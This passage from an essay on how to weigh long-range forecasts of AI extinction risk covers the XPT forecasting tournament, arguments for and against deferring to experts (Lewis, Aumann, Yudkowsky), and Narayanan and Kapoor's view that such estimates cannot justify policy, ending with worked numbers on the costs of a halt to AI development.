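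AI might eventually make long-range forecasting easier to study. Alexander describes an ideal experiment in which researchers remove all knowledge of recent events from a system and then have it forecast them. In principle, they could score thousands of 25-year forecasts in an afternoon. They would have to ensure that no later knowledge had leaked in. Even then, good forecasts of the twentieth century wouldn't prove that the system could foresee the effects of a technology with no precedent.

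### Whether to defer

No track record separates the two sides, so people have to decide how much to trust anyone's estimate without one. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and researcher, argues for deference in his 2017 essay "In Defence of Epistemic Modesty". He starts from the premise that a belief isn't more likely to be true because it is yours, and adds that on most questions many other people are at least as well informed and careful as you are. He concludes that you should give your own opinion only as much weight as a stranger's with the same qualifications, and usually adopt something close to the expert consensus.

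A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to support him, but it doesn't show that either side in the XPT was being irrational. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, two perfectly rational people can't knowingly disagree if they started with the same beliefs and each knows the other's current probability. Real people don't start with the same beliefs, and the XPT participants had very different ideas of how quickly the world can change.

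Deference is also difficult when the authorities disagree. Averaging the two XPT medians for extinction from AI gives 1.7%, and averaging their log odds gives 1.1%, but giving all the weight to one group gives either 0.38% or 3%. Choosing the weights takes the kind of personal judgment that Lewis wants people to distrust. He could reply that people who are unsure whom to trust should spread the weight around rather than give more of it to themselves. Scott Alexander gave the XPT results some weight, lowering his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to 20–25%, but he wouldn't go further because he found the superforecasters' arguments weak.

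If everyone defers, nobody contributes new information to the consensus. Lewis suggests keeping two estimates. You can tell others the one based on your own reasoning and act on the one that takes account of everyone else's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* that people should sometimes trust their own model over an institution's. He argues that a consensus is reliable when people can gain by correcting its mistakes, as a trader can with a mispriced share. Where nobody gains, mistakes can last for years, and he thinks an outsider can sometimes recognise such a situation. His main example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money and whose governors had no personal stake in getting it right. The bank later changed course, and in his view the economy improved. Yudkowsky was following economists he found convincing, so he was choosing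 between experts rather than ignoring them.

Yudkowsky's argument about incentives applies well to forecasts for 2100, since nobody will be rewarded for correcting one. But poor incentives only show that the consensus could be wrong, not in which direction, and a dissenter who forecasts the end of the century has no better incentives than the experts do. Any crank can also claim that the institutions are broken. Yudkowsky replies that people can misuse any rule, and that they should test their judgment with predictions and bets that resolve soon. This is sensible advice for most subjects, but for AI risk it assumes that short-run accuracy carries over to the long run, and the XPT found no sign of that.

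Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both approaches for government decisions. In a 2024 essay, they argue that a state should be able to justify restrictions to citizens who don't share its beliefs. A probability could provide that justification if it came from a record of similar events, as insurers' estimates do, or from a well-tested theory, as estimates of asteroid impacts do. Estimates of human extinction from AI have neither basis, so they rest on forecasters' personal judgment, and nobody can measure how good people are at forecasting unique or extremely rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy.

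A government that does nothing is also betting that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it can choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as making society more resilient to attacks. The XPT provides some support for this. When participants divided an extra $10,000 between ways of reducing existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI, despite their very different estimates. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1% risk and a 25% risk of mass death called for the same response.

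Their answer works less well for policies that would themselves do serious harm. Suppose a long halt to AI development would remove the risk entirely but do as much harm as a 2% chance of catastrophe. At the concerned group's estimate of 20%, the halt would do ten times as much good as harm, but at the sceptics' 0.12% it would do about seventeen times as much harm as good. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to impose the halt. That is a reasonable rule for limiting state power, but it leads to the same decision whether the true risk is 0.12% or 20%.
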